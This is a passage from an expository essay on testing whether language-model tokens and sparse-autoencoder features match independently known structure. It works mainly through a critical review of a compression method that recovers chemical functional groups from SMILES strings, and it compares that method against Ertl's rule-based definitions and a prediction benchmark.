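# Checking the learned tokens and internal features of language models against independently known structure

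## Learned units, and what it takes to check them

Language models contain units at two levels, both learned rather than specified in advance. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into short pieces, or tokens, using a vocabulary that an algorithm compiled from counts in a large corpus. The model, a neural network, then turns each token into long lists of numbers. Researchers search those numbers for features, which are properties of the input that the model learned to represent during training.

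Some of these units look meaningful. A tokeniser may cut "books" into "book" and "s", and a direction inside a network may become active whenever a text mentions the Byzantine Empire. Looking meaningful is weak evidence that a unit matches real structure, because people can find a theme in almost any short list of examples. A firmer test compares the learned units with a description of the data that somebody established without the model. Chemistry is convenient for this test because models can process molecules as lines of text and chemists already have names for the recurring parts of molecules. Proteins, genomes and the word parts of human languages allow the same test, with varying difficulty.

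### Tokens

Most language models use a tokeniser based on byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), because translation systems had a fixed list of words and handled other words badly.

The procedure splits every word into characters, counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Hugging Face's tutorial page *Unigram tokenization* has a toy corpus that can illustrate this: "hug" ten times, "pug" five times, "pun" twelve, "bun" four and "hugs" five. The most frequent pair is u+g, with 20 occurrences, so "ug" becomes a symbol. The next merges produce "un", with 16 occurrences, and then "hug", with 15. If merging stops there, "hugs" is split into hug+s, as a linguist would split it. Three merges later, "hugs" is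 a single token. The engineer chooses the number of merges, so whether a given unit exists depends partly on that choice.

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, proposed an alternative that works in the opposite direction. Unigram-LM starts from a vocabulary that is much too large and removes pieces from it. Every piece has a probability, and the probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

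P(x₁, …, xₘ) = p(x₁) × … × p(xₘ)

The tokeniser picks the most probable split. Take "hugs" again, and let the starting vocabulary hold every shorter string that occurs in the toy corpus. If raw counts serve as the probabilities, three splits tie exactly, because "h", "hu" and "hug" each occur 15 times and "ugs", "gs" and "s" each occur 5 times. Training breaks the tie with a procedure called expectation-maximisation. It weights every possible split of every word by its current probability, counts how often each piece turns up on average, and takes those averages as the new probabilities. One round gives this (the figures are counts, before division by their total):

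| Split of "hugs" | Raw counts | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| hug + s | 15 × 5 = 75 | 9.77 × 1.79 ≈ 17 |
| hu + gs | 15 × 5 = 75 | 2.41 × 1.73 ≈ 4 |
| h + ugs | 15 × 5 = 75 | 2.82 × 1.48 ≈ 4 |

The split hug+s scores highest because "hug" also occurs ten times as a word on its own. Treating that word as one piece fits far better than splitting it in two, so most of the credit goes to "hug" and little to "h" or "hu".

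Then comes the pruning. For each piece the algorithm asks how much less probable the whole corpus would become without it. Land and Pinter (2025), in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*, explain how the standard software answers this cheaply: it replaces the piece everywhere with its second-best split. Meister's *UnigramLM* (2025) writes the resulting loss for a piece v, with expected count c(v) and replacement pieces v₁, v₂ and so on, roughly as

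loss(v) ≈ c(v) × [log p(v) − log(p(v₁) × p(v₂) × …)]

Dropping a piece such as "international" does little harm if it is rare and if "inter" and "national" are both common. Kudo's version keeps the most useful 80% or so of the pieces in each round, never removes single characters, and stops when the vocabulary shrinks to the size the engineer chose.

As Kudo points out, both algorithms are compression schemes. BPE shortens a text by giving frequent strings their own symbols, while Unigram-LM minimises the length of a code in which frequent pieces take fewer bits. Neither objective includes grammar, or chemistry when the text represents a molecule. The split hug+s happens to match a linguist's analysis because of how often certain strings occur, and how many other splits match has to be tested.

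### Features inside a network

A neuron is a unit of a network that computes one number, its activation, from its inputs. A layer with a thousand neurons therefore produces a thousand numbers for each token, which we can picture as an arrow in a thousand-dimensional space.

Single neurons often don't correspond to single features, although they are the obvious place to look for them. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) describes superposition as storing distinct features along directions that are not at right angles to one another, in a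 space with too few dimensions to give each feature its own axis.

Two neurons and three features are enough to see how this can work. Draw three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the activation lies along the first arrow. Measured along that arrow it has length 1, and along each of the other two it has length −½, which a rule that sets negative numbers to zero wipes out. All three features are readable from two numbers. If two features occur together, each reads only ½, so the scheme pays off only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. And each neuron, being one axis of the plane, responds to at least two of the three features. (Polysemantic neurons are an observation and superposition is a theory about them, as the LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* insists. Neurons can mix concepts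 for other reasons.)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the arrows. Researchers run a finished model over a large body of text, collect the activations of one layer, and train a small second network to rebuild them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out a common form. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x′:

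z = ReLU(TopK(E(x − a) + b))

x′ = Dz + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, and a, b and c are learned lists of constants. TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the K largest entries and setting the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative entries to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x′ − x‖². Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. D is therefore a dictionary of directions, and each activation must be reconstructed from only a few of them.

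Other SAEs enforce sparsity without TopK. An older type adds λ‖z‖₁, the sum of the latents' absolute values times a constant, to the training loss, which pushes most latents to zero. A newer type, JumpReLU, keeps a latent only if it exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of active latents varies from token to token. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a JumpReLU SAE with a target average of 50 active latents per token.

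Many papers call the latents themselves features, which obscures the need to test whether a latent corresponds to anything the model represents. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, and a latent can help with that without any such correspondence.

### What makes ground truth external

The usual way to interpret a latent is to collect texts that strongly activate it, ask a language model what they have in common, and measure how well the resulting description predicts the latent's activity on other texts. Peng and colleagues describe this routine, which is useful for labelling thousands of latents. But because the description is derived from the latent itself, a high score shows that the latent's behaviour can be put into words, not that the latent corresponds to something already known to be there.

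External ground truth is a description of the structure in the data that someone fixed in advance, without using the model or method under test. If researchers list the structures after seeing the latents, they can always add an entry that fits. If the labels come from the model under test, or from a closely related one, agreement may only reflect shared errors.

Such a description can come from experts who curated it over years, as with a database of protein domains. A rule can also compute it, as when a program reports whether a molecule contains a ring. Or the experimenter can plant known features by generating data or building a model from them, so that the complete list of right answers exists before the test begins. Planted features give the cleanest scores but the least assurance that the result carries over to a real model. Curated lists describe real structure, but the experts compiled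 them for their own purposes and left things out.

### Molecules as text

Chemistry combines curation with computation. The SMILES notation writes a molecule as a line of text, in which letters stand for atoms and neighbouring letters are bonded. Hydrogen atoms are usually left out. An equals sign marks a double bond, and round brackets enclose a side branch. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is CC(=O)O, which stands for a carbon, then a second carbon with a double-bonded oxygen branching off it, then another oxygen. To write a ring, one breaks it open and puts the same digit on the two atoms at the break, so benzene, a ring of six carbons, is c1ccccc1. The lower-case letters mark the special bonding of such rings.

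A functional group is a small arrangement of atoms that chemists use to explain how molecules behave. For example, the C(=O)O at the end of acetic acid is a carboxylic acid group, and it makes the molecule an acid. *Compressing Chemistry Reveals Functional Groups* (Sharma and King, 2025) studies whether compression alone recovers such groups. Another example it gives is the beta-lactam group, which several antibiotics need in order to work. The paper also notes that no canonical list of functional groups exists, which matters a good deal for scoring.

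Strings in the text do not always match groups in the molecule. Chemists can also write acetic acid as OC(C)=O, which contains the acid group but not the string C(=O)O. Some strings do not represent a fragment of a molecule at all. "C(=O" has an unclosed bracket and "c1cccc" opens a ring without closing it, and Sharma and King exclude both kinds of string from their search. Worse, the same string can belong to different groups. Methyl acetate, CC(=O)OC, contains C(=O)O but is not an acid, because it has a carbon in place of the hydrogen on the last oxygen.

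SMARTS, a query language for molecular structure, deals with this by checking patterns against a molecule's atoms and bonds rather than its text. The pattern [CX3](=O)[OX2H1] matches a carbon with three neighbours, double-bonded to one oxygen and single-bonded to another that carries a hydrogen. A program using this pattern finds the group in both spellings of acetic acid and correctly finds nothing in methyl acetate. Experts choose the patterns, but a program can then apply them to any molecule, so researchers can label millions of molecules this way.

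### Scoring a match

For words, the ground truth can be a division into morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) uses such divisions at scale in its MorphScore benchmark. In the paper's example of the scoring, the correct division of "books" is book+s, but the tokeniser returns boo+k+s.

One can score the cuts. The tokeniser made two, and one of them is right, so precision (the share of its cuts that are correct) is 1/2. There was one true cut and the tokeniser found it, so recall (the share of true cuts found) is 1/1. Or one can score the pieces, also called spans. Of the three pieces only "s" is a morpheme, which gives a precision of 1/3, and of the two morphemes only "s" turned up, which gives a recall of 1/2. The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

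F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It comes to 0.67 for the cuts and 0.40 for the pieces. Span scoring is harsher because a piece counts only if both of its ends are right. Recall alone would be a poor measure for either cuts or pieces. A tokeniser that splits "books" into five letters has perfect recall on cuts because it finds the true one, and only its precision of 1/4 shows that the other three cuts are wrong.

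This kind of scoring needs a correct division of the whole string. Heidenreich (2026) observes in *Where to Cut, How Deep* that SMILES has none, because no authority has specified where a molecule's text should be cut. A chemist can identify a carboxylic acid and its atoms without deciding how to divide the rest of the string.

So the comparison for latents, and often for chemical tokens, treats the unit as a detector. The researcher picks a property that each molecule either has or lacks, takes the latent's highest value anywhere in the molecule's text, and counts any value above a threshold as a detection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 molecules contain a carboxylic acid. The latent exceeds the threshold on 120 molecules, and 80 of those contain the group. Precision is 80/120, or 0.67, recall is 80/100, or 0.80, and F1 is 0.73. Accuracy would overstate how well the latent performs. It is 94%, but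 a latent that never exceeded the threshold would get 90%, because 900 of the molecules lack the group.

Whether an F1 of 0.73 is good depends on how common the property is. A latent that is active on every molecule has perfect recall and a precision equal to the property's frequency, so its F1 serves as a baseline. For a group found in 100 of the 1,000 molecules, this baseline is 0.18, and 0.73 is far better. For a group found in 700 of them, the baseline rises to 0.82, and 0.73 would be a failure.

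Searching through many latents inflates the score further. Suppose each of 10,000 latents is active on ten molecules picked at random from 1,000, and a group occurs in ten of the 1,000. The average latent has an F1 of about 0.01, but the best one will, more likely than not, match at least three of the ten by chance, for an F1 of at least 0.30. Choosing the best latent on one set of molecules and reporting its score on another avoids this inflation.

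A fair comparison also needs baselines that could plausibly do as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested SAEs in which either the directions or the activity patterns were fixed at random values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on standard measures, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting labelled properties from a few latents. The model's own neurons are another baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in the MLP layers, a standard component of language models, are as sparse a basis for features as SAE latents. If a neuron detects carboxylic acids as well as the best latent does, the SAE adds nothing for detecting them. A network with random, untrained weights is also a useful control, because any match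 found there comes from the input text and not from anything the network learned.

### When a match fails, and when it succeeds

If no latent scores well on carboxylic acids, the model may still represent them and the SAE may have missed them. The choice of settings alone can cause this. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE learns incorrect features when it is allowed the wrong number of active latents. Researchers can check for a miss with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to predict a labelled property, here the presence of the acid group. If a probe on the same layer succeeds where every latent fails, the activations contained the information and the SAE did not isolate it.

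Another possibility is that the model does not use the unit. It may instead use larger or smaller fragments, or statistical regularities of the notation that chemists have no name for. If the probe also fails, that would support this explanation, but not conclusively, since a simple classifier can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. A tokeniser that splits a functional group has failed to make it a unit, but the model may still put the group back together in its later layers.

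A latent can also be clear and consistent but match nothing on the list. The list may then be incomplete. Chemists have no agreed list of functional groups, so a latent that picks out a real but unlisted arrangement of atoms will score as an error. The latent may equally be an artefact of the SAE, and someone has to examine the molecules to find out which it is. Planted features are valuable mainly because they come with a complete list and a known model, which rules out two of the three explanations and means that any failure is due to the method.

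Even a match well above every baseline shows only that a unit's activity correlates with a property, not that the model uses the property. For example, acid groups tend to occur in certain families of drugs, so a latent that tracks the family will score well on the group. A probe's high score is even weaker evidence, because the probe was trained on the labels and may rely on information that the model ignores. To show that the model uses the property, researchers have to switch the latent off or turn it up and check whether the model's output changes as the label predicts. That test also needs a baseline. On causal editing, one such test, the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built scored 0.73, and the trained ones scored 0.72.

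## Compressing molecules and recovering functional groups

Sharma and King used a program to describe almost three million molecules, written as SMILES strings, in as few bits as possible. They wanted to test whether the fragments it selected would match the functional groups that chemists already use. Chemists chose those groups by hand, and there is no standard list of them. If compression alone produced the same groups, that would suggest the choice was more than convention and offer an objective way to compile such a list.

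Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, links compression to explanation. In their preprint, Sharma and King start from the principle that a good explanation of data should also compress the data. The journal version, from March 2026, reverses this principle: good compression should reveal a good explanation. The experiment relies on the second principle, which is riskier because giving a string its own symbol may improve compression for several reasons. The string may explain something about molecules, but it may also be common because the notation keeps repeating it or because chemists deposited many similar compounds in the same database.

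### A codebook and a message

The minimum message length principle, which the computer scientist Chris Wallace developed from 1968 onwards, turns Occam's razor into arithmetic. Imagine a sender who has to transmit a data set. She first sends a hypothesis about the data, and then the data themselves in a code that is efficient if the hypothesis is true. An efficient code spends −log₂ P bits on an event of probability P, so an event that happens half the time costs 1 bit and an event that happens a quarter of the time costs 2. The total is

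length = −log₂ P(hypothesis) − log₂ P(data, given the hypothesis)

and the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. By Bayes's theorem, it is also the most probable hypothesis given the data. An elaborate hypothesis takes many bits to state, and it has to earn them back by shortening the rest of the message.

The hypothesis here is a codebook, which lists SMILES fragments with a probability and a replacement symbol for each. The underlying model is crude because it treats a molecule's text as a series of independent draws from the codebook and ignores which fragments tend to appear next to each other.

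Sharma and King's search program, FGCompress, builds the codebook one entry at a time:

1. List every string in the data up to a maximum number of symbols.
2. Discard the strings that cannot stand for a piece of a molecule.
3. For each remaining string, calculate how long the whole message would be if a new symbol replaced the string everywhere and the codebook gained an entry for it.
4. Add the string that gives the shortest message and start again. If no string shortens the message, stop.

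This resembles BPE, but BPE considers only pairs and an engineer chooses when it stops, while FGCompress considered strings of up to eight symbols in the main experiment and has its own stopping rule. The eight-symbol limit doesn't cap fragment size, because new candidates can contain symbols created earlier. For example, once X has replaced C=, the two-symbol string XO stands for C=O.

If the limit on fragment length is too low, the program can still miss good fragments. Sharma and King give the example of two molecules, CCN(=O) and CN(=O)CC, which share the piece CN(=O). With a limit of two symbols, the program finds CC and =O and then can go no further. If Y stands for =O, the next fragment would have to include (Y), which is three symbols long. The two-symbol parts "(Y" and "Y)" can't be used because their brackets don't match.

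Besides rejecting unclosed brackets and rings, the filter in step 2 requires a bond sign or a marker of three-dimensional arrangement to have at least one atom attached to it. It also bans the full stop, which in SMILES separates molecules that are not bonded to each other. Applied to C(=O), these rules reject ten of its fifteen substrings and keep C, O, =O, (=O) and C(=O). (The journal version counts eight valid ones, so the software may be a little more lenient than the printed rules.)

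### What an entry costs and what it saves

Sharma and King divide the message into three parts. The first sends the fragments in the codebook:

P₁ = log\*(number of fragments) + Σ over fragments [log\*(length of fragment) − Σ over its symbols log₂ P(symbol)]

P(symbol) is the symbol's frequency in the original data, which the sender and receiver both know beforehand. The function log\* gives the number of bits needed to send a whole number when they have not agreed on an upper limit. *Integer Distributions*, a reference page on such codes, defines it as log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n + …, continued while the terms are positive, plus a constant that Sharma and King leave out.

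Their example is the fragment CCCN, where C has probability ½ and N has probability ¼. Each of the three Cs takes 1 bit and the N takes 2. They give log\*(4) ≈ 2 bits for the length, for a total of 7. But log\*(4) is 2 + 1 = 3 by the formula, so the fragment takes 8 bits.

The second part sends the probabilities and the counts of everything in the vocabulary, which means the new symbols plus any original ones still in use. With N symbols in the data, M different ones among them, and sₘ as the count of symbol m,

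P₂ = log₂ [(N + M − 1)! / (M − 1)!] − Σ log₂ sₘ! + ½ log₂ ((M − 1)π) − 0.4

The third part sends the order in which the symbols occur. If all orders are equally likely, its cost is the logarithm of the number of possible orders:

P₃ = log₂ [N! / (s₁! × s₂! × … × s_M!)]

A data set of three tiny molecules, C(=O), N(=O) and S(=O), shows how the trade works. It has fifteen symbols. C, N and S occur once each, and the two brackets, the equals sign and the O occur three times each. X then replaces each (=O).

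| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Data | C(=O), N(=O), S(=O) | CX, NX, SX |
| Possible orders | 15!/(3!)⁴ = 1,009,008,000 | 6!/3! = 120 |
| Bits for the order | 29.9 | 6.9 |
| Bits for the codebook | 0 | 12.3 |

The codebook entry takes 3 bits for the length of the fragment and 2.3 bits for each of its four symbols, since each symbol makes up a fifth of the data. This adds 12.3 bits but saves 23 bits when sending the order of the symbols. The counts also take fewer bits to send, because the vocabulary shrinks from seven symbols to four.

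The printed formulas, however, seem to count the order twice. *Adaptive Code*, a page from the same reference site, derives the probability of a complete sequence, including its order, under this type of model. The negative logarithm of that probability is exactly the first two terms of P₂, so P₂ already includes the bits for the order, and P₃ adds them again. This overstates the savings from new entries. For example, nothing repeats in a data set consisting of the single molecule C(=O), yet replacing (=O) with X still saves about 6 bits by the printed sum. If the order is counted once, the replacement leaves the total unchanged.

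If the software follows the printed formulas, the error hardly affects the main experiment, because each leading fragment occurs in so many molecules that a few bits of codebook are negligible. The error could matter more when the program runs on a small data set until it stops by itself, because the program would accept too many rare fragments.

### Five hundred fragments from ChEMBL

Sharma and King ran FGCompress on 2,878,135 molecules from ChEMBL, a curated database of compounds with recorded biological activity. They stopped after 500 fragments to save computing time. The resulting codebook shortened the data by 30% compared with a code for single SMILES symbols.

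RDKit, a standard chemistry program, could turn 494 of the 500 fragments into SMARTS patterns, in some cases after adding a wildcard at one or both ends. Many of the patterns differed only in the digit that marks a ring, such as c1ccccc1 and c2ccccc2, which are both benzene. Removing these duplicates left 304 fragments.

Sharma and King then looked through the fragments by hand and recognised all of the top fifteen as well-known functional groups. The first five were carbonyl (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen), trifluoromethyl (a carbon carrying three fluorines), methyl (a carbon with three hydrogens), amide (a carbonyl bonded to a nitrogen) and benzene. Of the forty highest-ranked fragments that form a complete side branch, nearly all were standard groups too, including alcohol, nitrile and amine. Many others were side chains of amino acids, as expected in a database with many peptides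 (short chains of amino acids). Among 35 small ring fragments, they found familiar rings such as pyridine, furan and morpholine, as well as combinations of simpler groups.

The largest ring fragments are mostly not functional groups in the usual sense, but Sharma and King linked them to particular biological roles. One is part of desosamine, a sugar central to how macrolide antibiotics work. Another occurs in the antiviral drugs zidovudine, telbivudine and trifluridine, and a third mainly in antifungals such as fluconazole. A fragment found in lanosterol, the precursor of cholesterol, occurs in 169 ChEMBL entries from 85 publications. The program also found a chain of six amino acids that occurs in peptides designed to bind a protein involved in blood clotting.

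A fragment present in only 169 of nearly three million molecules can still get a codebook entry if it is long, because each replacement saves many bits. This helps the program find large, specific structures, but it also makes the result sensitive to which molecules chemists deposited. A laboratory that tests dozens of variants of one peptide will add dozens of copies of the same long string to the database. Since ChEMBL is a collection of biologically active molecules, almost any distinctive fragment from it will also appear in compounds of some medical interest. Showing that the large fragments are special in this respect would require looking up equally long fragments that the program did not select.

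### How good is the match?

Sharma and King conclude that functional groups emerge from compression. This is plausible given the fragments at the top of their list, but they report neither precision nor recall. They could not have calculated recall, because there is no agreed list of functional groups and so the total number is unknown. Yet they write in the abstract that the fragments contain "most human-curated functional groups", which is a claim about recall.

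Precision can be calculated over all 304 fragments, but the published discussion covers at most 96 of them: the top fifteen, the forty branches, the 35 small rings and the six large ones. The branches and rings are also the fragments most likely to look like functional groups. The complete list in Sharma and King's preprint includes many strings that chemists would not call functional groups, such as CCCCC (five carbons in a row) and nnc (part of an aromatic ring).

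Judging by hand also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The preprint described most of the small rings as "generally known functional groups", while the journal version says "generally known substructures". Sharma and King count the first fragment on the list, (=O), as carbonyl. But a carbonyl needs a carbon, and (=O) is only a double-bonded oxygen, which may be attached to carbon, sulphur, nitrogen or phosphorus. In the three-molecule example above, the program achieves net compression by extracting (=O), but only one of the molecules contains a carbonyl.

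How many matches would one expect by chance? Sharma and King don't estimate this in the article, and their supplementary file is only a list of the 500 fragments. Acetic acid gives a feel for the answer. Under the printed filter rules, CC(=O)O has ten distinct valid substrings:

C, O, CC, =O, (=O), C(=O), (=O)O, CC(=O), C(=O)O and CC(=O)O

A chemist could name nearly all the fragments on this list, such as methyl for C, ethyl for CC, carbonyl for C(=O), acetyl for CC(=O), and carboxyl for C(=O)O. Someone who drew fragments from it at random would therefore also "recover functional groups". Larger molecules allow more meaningless strings, and the compression ranking surely does better than chance there, but we don't know by how much. An easy test would be to draw random strings that pass the same filter, match them to the program's choices in length and frequency, mix the two sets, and ask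 chemists who don't know which is which to name them.

Such a control would also show how much the filter contributes. Sharma and King write that they use no prior chemical knowledge and exclude only strings with invalid syntax. But SMILES syntax itself encodes chemistry. Parentheses enclose a side branch and a pair of matching digits closes a ring, so a filter that requires both to be complete steers the search towards whole branches and rings, which are the kinds of pieces that chemists name. Running the program without the filter would show how often the string that compresses best is a piece of a molecule at all.

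The filter also makes mistakes in the other direction. SMILES can reuse a digit once a ring is closed, so two copies of "1" may belong to different rings. Sharma and King dropped one long fragment for this reason and report no other case, but several short strings in the preprint's list appear to have the same fault. One is c2-c2, which read literally would be a ring of two atoms. It most likely comes from places where one ring ends and the next begins.

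The list also contains different spellings of the same group. The amide group appears as both C(=O)N and NC(=O), which Sharma and King acknowledge is caused by the notation. In the preprint's unfiltered list, the first thirteen entries include a third version, C(N)=O. Nitro groups occur as both [N+](=O)[O-] and O=[N+]([O-]). The figure of 304 therefore counts strings, and the number of different groups must be lower. Splitting a group across several spellings also makes each spelling less likely to get a codebook entry, so a common group with many spellings may rank too low or be left out.

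Sharma and King address some of this by using canonical SMILES, a convention that gives every molecule one standard spelling. They also point out that common groups emerge despite the remaining duplicate spellings because they are so frequent. This is fair for common groups, but the canonical form is unique only for the molecule as a whole. The same amide can be written forwards in one molecule and backwards in another, depending on where the standard spelling begins.

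They also take the 494 successful conversions to SMARTS as a sign that the notation did little harm to the interpretability of the fragments. But a successful conversion shows only that a fragment is a well-formed query, which is true even of a plain carbon chain like CCCCC. They acknowledge that a complete remedy would require searching the molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds, in which an amide looks the same from either end, but this would take far more computing power. They suggest a compromise between the two approaches as future work.

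### A reference that a program can apply

Chemists have no canonical list of functional groups, but they do have several non-canonical ones. *An algorithm to identify functional groups in organic molecules* (Ertl, 2017) mentions a program called checkmol with about 200 groups, an extended version of it with 583 SMARTS patterns that also covers many rings, and about 500 patterns in the ZINC database of compounds. One could score the fragments against each list and report the range of scores.

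Ertl's own contribution was to replace the list with rules. The program marks certain atoms in a molecule and then joins marked atoms that are bonded to each other, and every connected cluster is a functional group. It marks

- every atom other than carbon and hydrogen;
- carbons with a double or triple bond to such an atom, or to another carbon, outside aromatic rings like benzene;
- carbons joined by single bonds to two or more oxygens, nitrogens or sulphurs that themselves have only single bonds;
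- all atoms of the small, reactive three-membered rings that contain an oxygen, nitrogen or sulphur.

In aspirin, for example, written CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, the rules mark all four oxygens and the two carbons double-bonded to an oxygen. These form two clusters of three atoms, an ester and a carboxylic acid. The methyl carbon and the benzene ring stay unmarked. Ertl also records what surrounds each cluster, including whether an oxygen carries a hydrogen, which distinguishes the acid from the ester. A codebook of strings can't distinguish them, because the text C(=O)O occurs in both.

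Ertl applied the rules to about 483,000 active molecules from ChEMBL and found 3,080 different groups. An amide was present in 41.8% of the molecules, but only 88 groups occurred in more than one molecule in a thousand, and 1,218 occurred in only one molecule.

With a reference like this, a program could find each learned fragment in the molecules by its atoms, which removes the spelling problem. It would then check whether those atoms coincide with one of Ertl's groups, cover only part of one, or extend into the rest of the molecule. Precision is the share of a fragment's occurrences that coincide with a group. Recall can now be measured too, probably against the 88 common groups, since a list of 304 fragments could never score above 10% against all 3,080. Running randomly chosen valid strings through the same procedure provides a baseline. *ErtlFunctionalGroupsFinder*, an open implementation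 of the rules, takes on average less than a millisecond per molecule on a standard workstation, so it could process Sharma and King's whole data set in under an hour.

Ertl's rules would recognise only two of the first five groups on Sharma and King's list, carbonyl and amide. They don't mark methyl or benzene at all, and they don't treat trifluoromethyl as a unit, because they mark its three fluorines but not the carbon that connects them. For a similar reason, they split morpholine, a ring with one nitrogen and one oxygen, into two groups. In aromatic rings such as pyridine, they mark only the single nitrogen.

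Sharma and King may still be right about benzene. Ertl deliberately excluded most rings because their variety is enormous. Ertl also writes that the algorithm is no "ultimate definition", since probably every medicinal chemist has a slightly different idea of what a functional group is. An alternative rule that Ertl tested more than tripled the number of groups. The software *ErtlFunctionalGroupsFinder* also gives different results depending on which definition of aromaticity it uses.

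Ertl compared the rules with checkmol on the same ChEMBL molecules, which gives some idea of how far two reasonable definitions can differ.

| Group | Molecules containing it, by checkmol | By Ertl's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary amide | 33.34% | 33.21% |
| Carboxylic acid | 9.93% | 9.39% |
| Ketone | 7.82% | 5.31% |
| Alkene (carbon–carbon double bond) | 8.63% | 4.46% |

Checkmol and Ertl's rules agree closely on most groups. They differ on simple groups that are often part of larger ones, because checkmol reports the simple group and Ertl's rules report only the larger cluster. Checkmol's categories also overlap. *Data-driven tailoring of molecular dipole polarizability and frontier orbital energies*, a study that used checkmol to sort molecules, notes that the molecules checkmol labels as alkylamines are also labeled as primary amines. The same learned fragment, such as C(=O), could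 therefore score well against checkmol and poorly against Ertl's rules. A good score against both would be much more convincing than a good score against either alone.

Sharma and King cite Ertl's algorithm and contrast it with theirs because it relies on prior chemical knowledge. That reliance is a drawback for discovering functional groups but an advantage for checking them, because Ertl developed the rules without using compression and fixed them years before anyone ran FGCompress.

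### Prediction as a second check

Lists and rules share the weakness of describing what chemists call a group. The glossary of IUPAC, the international body that standardises chemical terms, instead defines a *functional group* by its behaviour, as an atom or group of atoms with similar chemical properties wherever it occurs. Compressing SMILES strings gives no direct evidence about behaviour, because the program's input contains only structures and no measurements of what molecules do. Sharma and King nevertheless claim that functional groups are objectively useful in explaining biological activity because they emerge from compression. The ChEMBL run cannot support a claim that strong. The list of fragments includes the Boc group, which chemists attach to a molecule to protect a reactive part during synthesis and usually remove afterwards. It is frequent because of this use, regardless of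 what it does in the body.

Their second experiment does use measurements, from 24 data sets that each contain molecules tested against one human protein. The task is to predict a molecule's IC50, the concentration at which it blocks half of the protein's activity. Sharma and King ran FGCompress separately on each data set until it stopped, and turned each molecule into a fingerprint, a list of how often each fragment occurs in the molecule. They then trained a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, on 75% of the molecules and tested it on the rest. They repeated this five times with different random splits.

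They chose a linear model because a more powerful one could learn its own features from a poor fingerprint, which would make the comparison a weaker test of the fragments.

Three other representations went through the same procedure. MACCS is an established fingerprint of 166 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the molecule has a seven-membered ring. A Morgan fingerprint records each atom's surroundings up to a chosen distance, here two bonds. A formula assigns these fragments to a fixed number of slots, and sometimes puts different fragments in the same slot. The third representation consists of the internal numbers of MoLFormer-XL, a neural network trained on molecules.

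| Representation | Mean squared error, averaged over the 24 data sets | Data sets on which the learned fragments did better |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fragments | 0.69 | |
| Morgan | 0.75 | 18 |
| MoLFormer-XL | 0.78 | 21 |
| MACCS | 0.83 | 21 |

One of the 21 wins over MoLFormer-XL is a tie at the two decimal places reported. All three differences were statistically significant across the data sets. Results on single data sets are less reliable. On the dopamine data set, the learned fragments have a much lower error than MACCS in the preprint (0.73 against 0.90) but a higher one in the journal version (0.89 against 0.73). These shifts are many times larger than the reported standard errors. The overall ranking of the learned fragments against MACCS and Morgan is the same in both versions.

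This is better evidence than the naming exercise in one respect, because an IC50 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what counts as a group. The fragments clearly carry information about activity that a linear model can use. Sharma and King limit the claim to simple regression on molecules similar to those in training, and expect Morgan fingerprints to do better with random forests, which cope well with many uninformative features.

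It's less clear that the advantage comes from finding the right units. The learned fingerprint can be far longer than MACCS, which has 166 entries. Sharma and King mention a full codebook of 3,398 fragments in a timing test on data sets of 5,207 and 3,159 molecules. Their comparison with the Morgan fingerprint is fairer because they gave it the same length as the learned one, but the Morgan version they describe records only whether a fragment is present, while the learned one counts how often it occurs. The search for fragments also seems to have run on each data set before it was split into training and test sets, so the fragments were fitted to the test molecules' structures, though not to their activities. As with the naming exercise, they report no comparison with fragments picked at random from the valid strings. A few thousand random fragments, counted in the same way, might predict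 activity quite well.

The result also doesn't bear directly on functional groups. The 24 codebooks are different from the ChEMBL list that Sharma and King inspected, and they don't report how many of the entries are recognisable groups, so the long, unnamed fragments could account for most of the result. Combining the two checks would resolve this. One could use Ertl's rules to sort each codebook into fragments that coincide with a functional group and fragments that don't, train a model on each set, and compare both with models trained on random fragments of similar length and frequency. If the fragments that coincide with functional groups predicted better than both the other set and the random fragments, the agreement with chemists' groups would be evidence about how molecules behave.

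## Whether different tokenisers find the same chemistry

FGCompress's codebook may reflect its search method as much as the molecules, so it helps to run other algorithms on similar data. If molecules contain a set of standard units and compression is a good way to find them, tokenisers that compress in different ways should produce similar vocabularies. Agreement alone would not prove that the shared pieces are chemical units, because every algorithm also picks up patterns that come from the SMILES notation. But if BPE and Unigram-LM, which are both compression schemes, produce very different vocabularies, then not every compression scheme recovers functional groups.

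### Three vocabularies from ChEMBL

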